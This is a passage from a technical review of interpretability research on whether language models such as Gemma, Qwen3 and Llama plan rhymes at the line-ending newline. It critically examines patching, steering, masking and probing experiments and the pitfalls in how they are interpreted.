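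## Why can a strong effect appear when no plan is being read?

An intervention at the newline can destroy or change a rhyme even if the model stores no plan there. It may damage the model broadly, bring in information besides the rhyme, or force information along a route the model doesn't normally use. In other cases, the effect comes from how the researcher chose the heads or counted the rhymes.

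### Unfamiliar internal states

During training, a model only processes states that arise from ordinary text. An intervention can create states unlike any of these, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when a patch combines two ordinary states. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the ordinary states are those within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then ordinary. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0) and therefore not ordinary.

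They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved the states of real models away from those that ordinary inputs produce. They call this divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't activate. In a couplet, a newline state from the "fear" poem is ordinary by itself, but no text produces it alongside the cue word "fright". A mask also creates an unusual situation, because the second line could always attend to the newline in training.

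If the rhyme disappears, it makes sense to check what else changed, such as the line's length, its grammar, and the probability of words unrelated to the rhyme. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the newline, the share of lines that repeated a word at least three times rose only from 2.6% to 3.5%, which chance could explain. But the lines also shrank from 7.4 to 6.1 words, so a single measure can miss some of the damage.

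### Attention sinks and punctuation

General damage is especially likely when a mask removes an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little information. In many language models this is the first token of the text. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) cites Xiao and colleagues' 2023 explanation that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a head of this kind in Gemma-3-4B. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that removing the start-of-text token can make a model much worse, especially on long texts.

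Punctuation can play a similar role. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* found that punctuation marks in a translation model attracted attention in proportion to their frequency in the training data. *Think in Sentences* (2026) found that special markers between sentences attracted even more attention than ordinary punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that punctuation tokens were both necessary and sufficient to maintain performance in several layers of GPT-2, but this was much less true of DeepSeek and not true of Gemma at all. Masking a newline may therefore do less general damage in Gemma, which several couplet studies use, although newlines have a more specific function in verse than in prose.

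A good control would block other positions that together receive as much attention as the newline. None of the couplet studies seems to have used one. In the earlier example, a head at "starving" gives the newline 0.30 of its weight. Blocking a random word with a weight of 0.01 would be too weak a comparison because it would hardly disturb this head. A researcher could instead block several positions whose weights add up to about 0.30, so that both masks redistribute the same amount of attention. The control should not block the cue word, which may supply the rhyme, or the first token, which may be a sink. If the newline has most of the weight, the other positions can't add up to a fair match.

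The newline after the heading "A rhyming couplet:" can serve as another control. It comes before the poem, so it can't contain the rhyme. If blocking it also stops the model from rhyming, the model probably depends on newlines in some general way.

### A landmark instead of content

Even if only the newline after the first line matters, it may help attention heads find the relevant tokens without containing the planned word itself. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, when Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, separating the entries with newlines instead of spaces raised its attention to the correct entry by 25%. The newlines didn't contain the answer, but they helped the model find it. Something similar may happen in verse, since Hanna and Ameisen found that suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line stopped most Qwen3 models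 from rhyming but left their text fluent.

A researcher can test whether later words use the newline as a landmark or depend on its content. The test replaces the newline's values but keeps its keys, so that heads still attend to it. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Change at the newline | Newline supplies the rhyme | Newline only marks the end of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Mask it | Rhyme lost | Rhyme lost |
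| Replace its values with an average over many poems | Rhyme lost | Original rhyme |
| Replace its values with those from a poem with another rhyme | Donor's rhyme | Original rhyme |

Each poem in the average should have a first line with as many tokens as the recipient's, because heads may also use the newline's values to work out how far back the cue word is.

### Routes that only a patch activates

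Many studies change a state only along a chosen direction, which is a weighted combination of the state's numbers. Distributed alignment search finds the direction by adjusting it until the patched model gives the donor's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can produce the donor's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

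Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* by way of three internal values:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is zero for every input, so only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose the recipient's input is 1, the donor's is 5, and a researcher patches the direction that weights *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The patch raises their sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, so the three values become 3, 2 and 1. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the donor's answer. This happens because the inputs differ in *h*₁, which has no effect on the output, and patching along the shared direction turns part of that difference into a change in *h*₂, which does. The researcher might wrongly conclude that *h*₁ and *h*₂ normally carry the input to the output.

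Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it completes a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They learned a direction in the hidden state of one MLP and patched it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. This lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, whereas patching the MLP's whole hidden state raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, patching the rest lowered the difference by only 13.5%. A direction they learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test, and they consider it a faithful account of what the model does.

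Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also point out that the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can exaggerate an effect, since it halves when the probability of a name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that changes the difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

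The main technical objection is to the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. In the toy network, patching *h*₃ gives the donor's answer of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that it gives only 1.8 after the removal, so the test would reject the value that actually carries the input. That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than before. When Makelov and colleagues restore it to full length, the output is 5 for both *h*₃ and the misleading direction. In such a small network, neither version of the test distinguishes the two. This is a real limit of the test, but it doesn't explain why most of the effect in GPT-2 disappeared.

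Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often patches succeed for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways, which were inactive on every test prompt, to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. After each intervention, they switched the pathways off to see whether the result had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful interventions using learned directions depended mainly on the hidden pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway.

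Measuring how far a patched state lies from ordinary states didn't expose these cases. On the same task, interventions that worked through a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to ordinary states than the others. Holding all later neurons within their usual range and checking how much of the effect remained worked better, but this was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% in one setting, where the researchers had deliberately kept the learned direction away from the part of the state that carries the real signal. Outright cases seem rare unless the method is designed to find them, but the test would miss subtler ones.

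A simpler check is to compare the direction with the whole state, because patching the whole state involves no learning. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that learned directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way. In one example, patching a direction just before the output moved the answer by 2.98 times the difference between the donor and recipient runs. Patching the whole state there moves the answer by exactly that difference, so the rest of the state must contribute roughly −1.98 times the difference. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of using training that rewarded larger effects.

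They also repeated their patches with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the recipient run. In a film review, patching the whole state at a verb moved the answer by 9% of the difference between the runs, and patching the learned direction moved it by 86%. With the attention weights fixed, patching the learned direction also moved it by only 9%, so the larger effect had come mainly from later positions attending more to the verb.

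For a couplet, any steering at the newline should be compared with a patch of the newline's whole state. If steering changes the rhyme and the whole-state patch doesn't, the steering is poor evidence that the model reads the rhyme there. Ma and Rui replaced the whole state in Gemma-3-27B, so their results are stronger in this respect. The concern applies more to the experiments on Claude models because they added chosen features or an edited difference to the newline.

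### What else the donor state carries

Replacing the whole state has its own drawback, because it also brings in the topic and grammar of the donor's poem. Suppose the recipient's first line ends in "fright", the donor's first line is "At midnight all the crowd began to cheer", and more lines end in "year" after the patch. The newline may have supplied the sound of "cheer" or the topic of New Year's Eve. The donor line "At midnight all the crowd began to sing" can help separate these explanations. If it also makes "year" more common, the topic accounts for at least part of the effect.

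Grammar can have a similar influence. If the donor's first line ends mid-sentence, its newline may contain information about what has to follow, which favours some closing words over others. A minimal pair keeps such differences small. For his newline patches, Jacopin used poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. He also patched states at a position before that word, where the poems' states are identical and the patch should change nothing. An earlier version of his code failed this check, which revealed a bug.

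Even in a minimal pair as close as "fright" and "fear", the words differ in meaning. Averaging over several donor words with the same rhyme, such as "fear", "cheer" and "pier", makes it less likely that the meaning of one word explains the result.

### Testing heads on the prompts that selected them

Chance can make heads look important on the prompts used to select them. Suppose 1,000 heads have no effect and each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest measured effect will then typically be about 6.5 points. On new poems, the same head would probably have a measured effect close to zero.

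Ma and Rui reduced this risk by ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the cue word, rather than by their effect on the rhyme. But they settled on five heads by comparing different numbers of heads on the same few pairs of prompts. A test on new pairs would show whether these five are enough for other poems.

The risk is greater with learned directions, because training searches far more possibilities. In one experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained on. Testing on new prompts would reveal this, but it doesn't remove every bias. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested directions just before the output on new prompts from one benchmark. The effect still exceeded that of the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases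 where this was possible, because training had exaggerated something that all the prompts shared.

### When the measure counts the intervention itself

A measure can also count the researcher's own intervention as a success. Jacopin found an example in his steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B. He gave the model the first three lines of a poem and let it write the fourth. At the newline before the fourth line, he suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around". For each combination of four poems and three random seeds, he generated 60 lines with steering and 60 without, for a total of 720 each.

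The added word opened 703 of the steered lines and none of the others. In one steered line, "Around the town, she went about," the steering determined the next word, but the line still ended in the original rhyme.

Jacopin preregistered his measure of success as the number of lines whose last word belonged to the rhyme family of "around". This number rose from 21 to 38, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.03). But a line could now meet the criterion by repeating the word that the steering had inserted, so he recounted the lines under stricter criteria, three of which are in the table.

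| Lines that count as redirected | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Last word is in the rhyme family of "around" (registered measure) | 21 | 38 |
| The same, but the last word isn't "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| The same, but "around" doesn't occur before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| The same, but "around" doesn't occur anywhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Once Jacopin excluded lines that end in "around", the remaining rise from 17 to 23 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). When he excluded all lines that contain "around", the count fell from 17 to 0. He concludes that steering removes the redirected rhymes that the model would have produced by itself.

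The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. With steering, 703 of the 720 lines contain "around", so the strictest criterion leaves only 17 eligible lines. Without steering, it leaves 715, of which 17 (2.4%) end in the rhyme family of "around". At that rate, the 17 eligible steered lines would include an average of 0.4 such endings, so finding none is unremarkable. The recount shows that the original rise is no evidence of a redirected rhyme, but it can't show that steering prevents one. Jacopin also chose the stricter criteria after seeing the data and labels the recount exploratory.

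A better control would have the unsteered model complete lines that begin with "Around". If these end in words like "found" as often as the steered lines do, the visible first word is enough to explain the rhymes, and no other information needs to have passed from the newline to the end of the line.

Jacopin gives two further examples of misleading measures, from experiments in which the prompt ended just before the rhyme. In Qwen3-0.6B, steering made the target word 33,860 times more likely, but its probability reached only 0.9%. In almost all his tests, steering worked best at the last token of the prompt. This does not show that the model chooses the rhyme there, because any signal is more likely to affect the next word if it enters right before that word. When he added random features instead, 25 of 30 also had their largest effect at the last token, each on the word it promotes.

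## Do tokens in the second line need to read the end of the first?

Maar and colleagues tested this directly on Gemma-3-27B. They had the model write second lines with normal attention, without attention to the cue word, without attention to the newline, and without attention to either. They counted how many lines ended in the right rhyme family and how often the model restored that family in the regeneration test, where it sees only the second line without its last word.

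With both positions blocked, the model no longer did the task well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, although the regeneration rate was highest with normal attention. The second line therefore needs to read the end of the first, but either position is largely enough. In the two-by-two design, this pattern means that the two sources can replace each other, but it doesn't show which one the model normally uses.

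The loss in regeneration suggests that the model normally uses both the newline and the cue word. If it used the cue word only as a backup, blocking it should have made no difference. But blocking the cue word hides its meaning as well as its sound. Without access to "brick", the model may write a second line that has less to do with houses and walls, which makes the last word harder to guess whatever the rhyme. Maar and colleagues did not block any other positions for comparison, so the loss could also come from a more general disturbance.

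### Could the newline still read the cue word?

How much the experiment shows about the newline depends on which positions the mask stopped from reading the cue word. The newline comes after the cue word and gets the rhyme from it through the write edge. If the mask applied to every later position, it also cut the write edge, so the newline held no rhyme information and blocking the cue word alone should have been as harmful as blocking the newline as well. If the mask applied only to the second line, the newline could still read the cue word and pass on the rhyme. The table shows the results expected from a model that can use either source.

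| Positions that the mask affects | Cue word blocked | Newline blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later positions, including the newline | Rhyme lost | Rhyme kept | Rhyme lost |
| Only the second line | Rhyme kept | Rhyme kept | Rhyme lost |
| Result in Gemma-3-27B | Largely kept | Largely kept | Largely lost |

Maar and colleagues write that the mask allows "no information flow from these tokens to later positions". Taken literally, those later positions include the newline, but their result matches the narrower mask. A mask can end up narrower by accident if it is applied only once the model starts to generate, because the model has already computed the newline's state with full access to the cue word.

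With the wider mask, the rhyme must have reached the second line in some other way. It could have leaked through the word before the cue word. A model predicts the next token at every position, so in "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the position of "reddish" may already contain a guess at "brick". The rhyme could also have leaked through a cue word that the model splits into several tokens, if the mask covered only the last of them. Gemma 3 models split only about a third of the rhyming words in this dataset. However, both leaks would also have been open when the researchers blocked the cue word and the newline together, and the model did badly then. A leak could explain the results only if the newline could use it and the second line couldn't, which seems unlikely.

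If the mask was the narrower one, the condition without the cue word is good evidence that the newline stores something. Tokens in the second line could not read "brick" and still produced a rhyme for it, so the newline must have held at least the sound. This would rule out that Gemma-3-27B can rhyme only by returning to the cue word. With the wider mask, the same condition would be almost no evidence about storage. In the condition without the newline, the model rhymed from the cue word alone. This result is easier to interpret because the cue word comes before the newline, so its state is the same under either mask.

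The narrower mask would also make the failure with both positions blocked more informative. The model predicts the first word of the second line from the newline's state, so that word could still have reflected the rhyme. Apparently, it did not carry enough information for the model to recover the rhyme in the rest of the line.

### Steering at the cue word and at the newline

Maar and colleagues also steered models towards a different rhyme. For each rhyme family they collected 105 first lines, used 85 of them to compute the average state at a given position and layer, and kept 20 for testing. The steering vector is the difference between the averages for two families:

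steering vector = average state for the new rhyme − average state for the original rhyme

They added this vector at a single position and let the model write the second line, for 20 pairs of rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ake". Steering at the cue word worked in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, and only in some middle layers. It worked in the versions of these models with and without instruction tuning, so the newline's role probably doesn't come from that training.

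Steering at the cue word and steering at the newline test different things. When a researcher changes the cue word's state in an early layer, the newline later receives the new rhyme through the write edge, so a second line that uses the new rhyme could have read it from either position. When the researcher changes the newline in a middle layer, the cue word keeps its original state, so the two positions hold different rhymes. In the two Gemma models, the second line usually used the new rhyme even then, and steering at the newline was only somewhat less effective than steering at the cue word.

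This is better evidence than the knockout about which source the model normally uses. Gemma-3-27B can rhyme from the cue word alone, yet it tended to follow the newline when it could read both positions. The main weakness is that the vector, an average over 85 lines, may contain a cleaner rhyme signal than any real newline does, so it could override a cue word that would outweigh an ordinary newline. For the other models, the same kind of vector changed the rhyme at the cue word, which shows that the method works. But Maar and colleagues steered one layer at a time, which could miss a rhyme that builds up at the newline over several layers.

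A steering vector might also work without any representation of sound if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, because the vector could simply swap one token for another. Maar and colleagues found that most rhyming words are single tokens, and that words split into several tokens often end in different ones. Gemma 2, for example, splits "flair" into "fla" and "ir", and "glare" into "g" and "lare". When they restricted the test to cue words that are single tokens in every model, the results hardly changed.

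Steering with individual features had a similar effect in Gemma2 9B. One feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and another on words that rhyme with "deep". When the difference between the two was added at the newline after "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", 832 of 1,000 second lines ended with the "night" rhyme, as in "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night". Without steering, the "night" feature is also active at the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the newline, which fits the fact that newline steering failed in that model.

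All of these results concern rhyme families, so they could be explained by a newline that held only a sound. To test whether the newline holds a particular word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer the model between "night" and "light", two words that rhyme. They wrote first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other and kept only those after which the model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each word. They used these lines to compute steering vectors at the newline, then applied the vectors after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

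The steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The effect in the larger model suggests that its newline encodes more than a sound. The extra information may be a topic rather than a planned word, because lines that lead to "night" also tend to be about darkness, and the vector would include that topic. The experiment used a single test line, so it can't distinguish between the two. Maar and colleagues think that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

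### Two heads that read the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues looked for the attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and searched the middle of the second line for places where the steering strongly changed the next word. For example, after the "brick" line, the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring" and continued with "every trick". With steering towards "-ain", the more likely continuation was "sun and rain".

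They then ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two heads, L30H3 (head 3 in layer 30) and L31H15, with those from the steered run, only at the last token before the two versions diverge. The table shows the logit of the new ending's first token minus that of the original ending's first token, so a positive number means that the new ending's token is more likely.

| Cue word | Original ending | New ending | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Effect recovered |
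|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 66% |

Two heads therefore account for most of the effect in each couplet, although in the last one the model still preferred its original ending. The measured word comes before the rhyme. By making "sun" more likely than "every", the heads help set up a phrase that ends in "rain", which is a short piece of backward planning. The evidence comes from only four couplets, at positions the researchers picked because steering had a large effect there.

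Both heads attend to the cue word and to the newline and hardly to anything else. Without the contributions from other positions, the output of such a head at position *i* is:

output(*i*) = *W* × [*A*(*i*, cue) *v*(cue) + *A*(*i*, newline) *v*(newline)]

Steering at the newline can't change the value at the cue word, because the cue word comes earlier in the text. The change these heads pass on must therefore come from the newline's value or from a shift in attention between the two positions. So the heads can read the newline, at least when a researcher has put a new rhyme there.

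In an ordinary couplet, however, the cue word and the newline both support the same rhyme, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Suppose a head gives the cue word a weight of 0.6 and the newline a weight of 0.3. It would pass on 30% of any change at the newline, and a large enough change could redirect the line. Yet in a normal run, the cue word would have twice the newline's weight. If Maar and colleagues had steered at the cue word, they might have found the same two heads. To identify the source, a researcher would have to replace the keys and values these heads receive, one position at a time.

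In this model, the heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they contribute significantly to the next word only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the second line. An attention map alone would therefore give the wrong impression of when the rhyme matters. The MLPs that turn the information from these heads into specific words are in layers 30 to 39, and patching them recovers almost the entire effect of steering.

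### How much the second line prepares for its rhyme

If tokens early in the second line read the rhyme, the words before the ending should depend on it. Maar and colleagues measured this at each position by comparing the model's predictions with and without steering. They counted how often the most likely next token changed, and how often the two probability distributions differed by more than a fixed threshold. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme. After the first word, "Now", the most likely next word changed from "it" to "all", although the two distributions were still similar overall.

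Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally showed such changes at more positions. The point in the line where the changes began depended much less on size. Among couplets that the models rhymed reliably, rhyming was no better when the changes began earlier, and sometimes a model wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line should have ended.

A changed word does not necessarily lead up to the rhyme, and the regeneration test better detects whether it does. The models restored the new rhyme after steered lines about as often as they restored the original rhyme after ordinary lines. In Gemma-3-27B, the rates for individual rhyme families were also similar. The steering had therefore changed the earlier words so that they suited the new rhyme.

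This is good evidence that the second line uses information from the end of the first before it reaches its own last word. But in most of the models the steering worked only at the cue word, so the result is not evidence of a stored plan.

### Qwen3 looks back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters complete couplets, and found that much of the reading from the first line happens late in the second. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. For each model, they took up to 100 correctly rhymed couplets and traced the features that contributed to the last word. Features that signal the approaching end of the second line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound.

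Their graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they alone can't show that a feature makes a head attend to earlier tokens. Hanna and Ameisen tested this step with separate interventions, identifying features by the texts that activate them most strongly. "End of line" features are mostly active on the token just before a newline, and "near end of line" features are active two to four tokens before one. The table gives the effects on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, for all models except the smallest.

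| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reverse the "end of line" features at the end of the first line (−5 times their value) | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Reverse the "near end of line" features throughout the second line (−5 times) | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Strengthen the "near end of line" features from the third token of the second line (5 times) | The rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
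| Redirect the attention of five heads away from the end of the first line | 20% to 30% more lines rhyme than after reversing the "near end of line" features, but far fewer than 100% |

The first two interventions act on opposite ends of the same attention edges. Features in the first line probably influence the keys, which make the end of that line easy to find, while features in the second line probably influence the queries, which determine when the heads attend to it. Strengthening the second-line features also caused too many rhymes, as if the line were always about to end, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

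The last intervention is the closest to a knockout of read edges. To choose the heads, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the "near end of line" features and looked for the five heads that lost the most attention to the end of the first line. They then left the features alone and moved only this attention to the first token of the text, where it also goes when they suppress the features. If *e* is the end of the first line, each head's output changes by:

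change in output = *A*(*i*, *e*) × *W* × [*v*(1) − *v*(*e*)]

Unlike ordinary masking, this leaves the weights of the other positions unchanged. If the reported difference of 20% to 30% means percentage points, fewer than half of the lines still rhymed. Five heads out of several hundred or more therefore account for much of the rhyming in these models, and blocking them reduces rhyming less than reversing whole groups of features does.

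The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen tested only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so the rate started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it. They also report no comparison with five random heads. When a line still rhymed, the model may have used other heads. Some of these rhymes may also have been luck, though most probably weren't.

### Why the two studies disagree about preparation

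Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of second lines took on the new rhyme, or as much as 60% if rhymes that share only a vowel count. This is a large effect for models that rhyme in at most about 60% of ordinary couplets (80% if shared vowels count), so the second line clearly depends on the sound at the end of the first.

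The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two smallest models, the new line diverged from the original no earlier than expected from random sampling, but in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, it diverged earlier. In their variant of the regeneration test, however, these changes did little to make the new rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models, found that steered lines do prepare for the new rhyme.

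Differences between the tests can explain part of this. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and stop steering, so the remaining words are the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line in place and continue to steer while the model chooses the last word. This gives the model a strong signal about the new rhyme, so a weak clue in the second line may make no visible difference. Their test measures whether the earlier words help a model that already has the rhyme, which is a harder condition to meet. The prompts also differed, with Hanna and Ameisen putting the first line inside an instruction to write only the next one, and Maar and colleagues using a short heading.

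The Qwen3 models may prepare over shorter distances. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the rare features for specific words, such as "night", in the middle of children's stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the results were coherent, contained the word and had preceding words adapted to it, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". This resembles "sun and rain" in Gemma2 9B, where two heads helped set up a phrase just before its end.

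### Does a late look-back mean recomputation?

The late look-back in Qwen3 fits the account in which the model returns to the cue word, because the model seems to choose "laid" only after it has retrieved the sound of "stayed".

However, the timing alone is weak evidence for recomputation. A model could store "rabbit" at the newline and not use it until the last word of the line. Its heads would also attend back late, but they would read a finished choice. In Qwen3, the content that the heads bring back favours recomputation, because it is mostly a vowel and a final consonant. Even these are partly a stored result, since the model has already computed how "stayed" sounds by the end of the first line, and tokens in the second line read that sound instead of deriving it again from the spelling.

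The method also makes late reading easier to find than early reading. Hanna and Ameisen traced the computation behind the last word of the second line, with the rest of the line already in place. If, near the start of that line, a head had read the rhyme and used it to choose a verb, the graph for the last word might not have included that head. Graphs for words in the middle of the line could reveal it. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding sound features also missed many, so they may have overlooked some of the information at the end of the first line.

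A head in Llama 3.2 seems to do something similar when the model has to rhyme immediately. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) asked the model to rhyme with a given word. In three examples, head 13 in layer 12 attended from the final token directly to that word. The researchers also changed the vowel in the word's initial vector. When the change was strong enough, rhymes for "leet" tended to switch to words with a different vowel. This makes it plausible that models learn a general way to retrieve a word's sound when they need a rhyme. But the task has no second line to prepare, so the experiment could only have found a head that looks back when the rhyme is due.

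## Does the newline hold the rhyme, and how does it get there?

Gemma-3-27B can still rhyme if its second line loses access to either the newline or the cue word, but not if it loses both. This result doesn't show which position the model follows when the two indicate different rhymes, or whether other models store the rhyme at the newline at all. Ma and Rui examined both questions in 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters: six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma-3 and four of Llama-3.

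### Probes find the rhyme at many newlines

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, deleted the second lines, and had each model write new ones. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the closing rhyme's token from the state at one position and layer, and tested the probes on the other 200.

In the largest model of each family, the probes did best at the cue word and at the newline. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is, so the result reflects more than what any state reveals about later text.

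The probes were much less accurate at the first few words of the second line than at the newline. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between the newline and the next position grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear gap, but the largest ones did.

The probes' low accuracy inside the second line suggests that the models don't pass the rhyme along from word to word, at least not in a form that a linear probe can find. Later tokens probably read it from the end of the first line when it is needed, but the probes can't show whether they read it from the cue word or from the newline. The probes also can't show that the newline holds a particular word. One of the two scores counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five, and a probe that picked up only the sound of "fright" could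 often rank "night" that high.

### Only Gemma-3-27B follows a donor's newline

To find out which position the models use, Ma and Rui patched states between five pairs of first lines. Besides "fright" and "fear", the cue words were "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". For example, when the donor's state for "joy" replaced the one for "bliss", a model continued the supplied opening "until they all" with "became a toy".

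They sampled 20 lines per pair, or 100 per model. The table shows how many lines took on the donor's rhyme when all layers were patched at once.

| Model | Cue word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
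| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing the newline's state had a substantial effect on the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could find the rhyme at the newline, but replacing the newline's state changed almost nothing.

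The 7% in three of the Qwen3 models may not be pure chance, because patching the words after the newline never produced the donor's rhyme in any model. But seven lines out of 100 could all come from one pair of prompts, so this is at most a hint that these models use the newline slightly.

In Gemma-3-27B, two thirds of the lines followed the donor's newline, although the second line could still read the original cue word. The first word of the line can't have passed on the new rhyme, because that word came from the prompt. The other opening words don't seem to relay it either. They could read the donor's newline in the donor run, but copying any one word's state from that run into the recipient run had no effect. Several words might still relay the rhyme together, and the experiment did not cover words the model wrote later in the line.

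### Five heads that carry the rhyme to the newline

The newline character is the same in every poem, so any information about the rhyme at its position must come from earlier tokens through write edges. In Gemma-3-27B, a patch at the cue word works well in early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patches at the newline begin to work. By then the newline position already contains the sound of the original cue word, so changing the cue word comes too late. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

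A search of layers 27 to 45 for heads that attend strongly from the newline to the cue word found three that give the cue word almost all of their attention weight: head 4 in layer 30 (0.99) and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 (0.97 and 0.95). The next two, head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28, are in a group with weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

They then tested the heads with path patching in two stages:

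1. Run the recipient prompt with the donor's state at the cue word, and save what each candidate head adds at the newline.
2. Run the recipient prompt again with its own cue word, but give the chosen heads their saved outputs at the newline.

In the second run, the cue word is "fright" again, and information about "fear" can enter only through the chosen heads. Patching the five heads gave 57% of lines the donor's rhyme. Replacing the newline's whole state did so for 63% of lines at the best layer, so the heads recovered 90% of that effect. Random heads had no effect, and neither did a control set of heads chosen for the comma. Patching MLP outputs at the newline produced the donor's rhyme in none of 100 lines, although the true rate could be as high as 4%.

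The 90% figure is rough, since it comes from only five prompt pairs and its confidence interval extends past 100%. The number of heads isn't exact either. Sets of five to nine heads gave 44% to 57%, while a set of 15 gave only 32%. This drop may be noise, or the extra heads may bring in something that conflicts with the rhyme.

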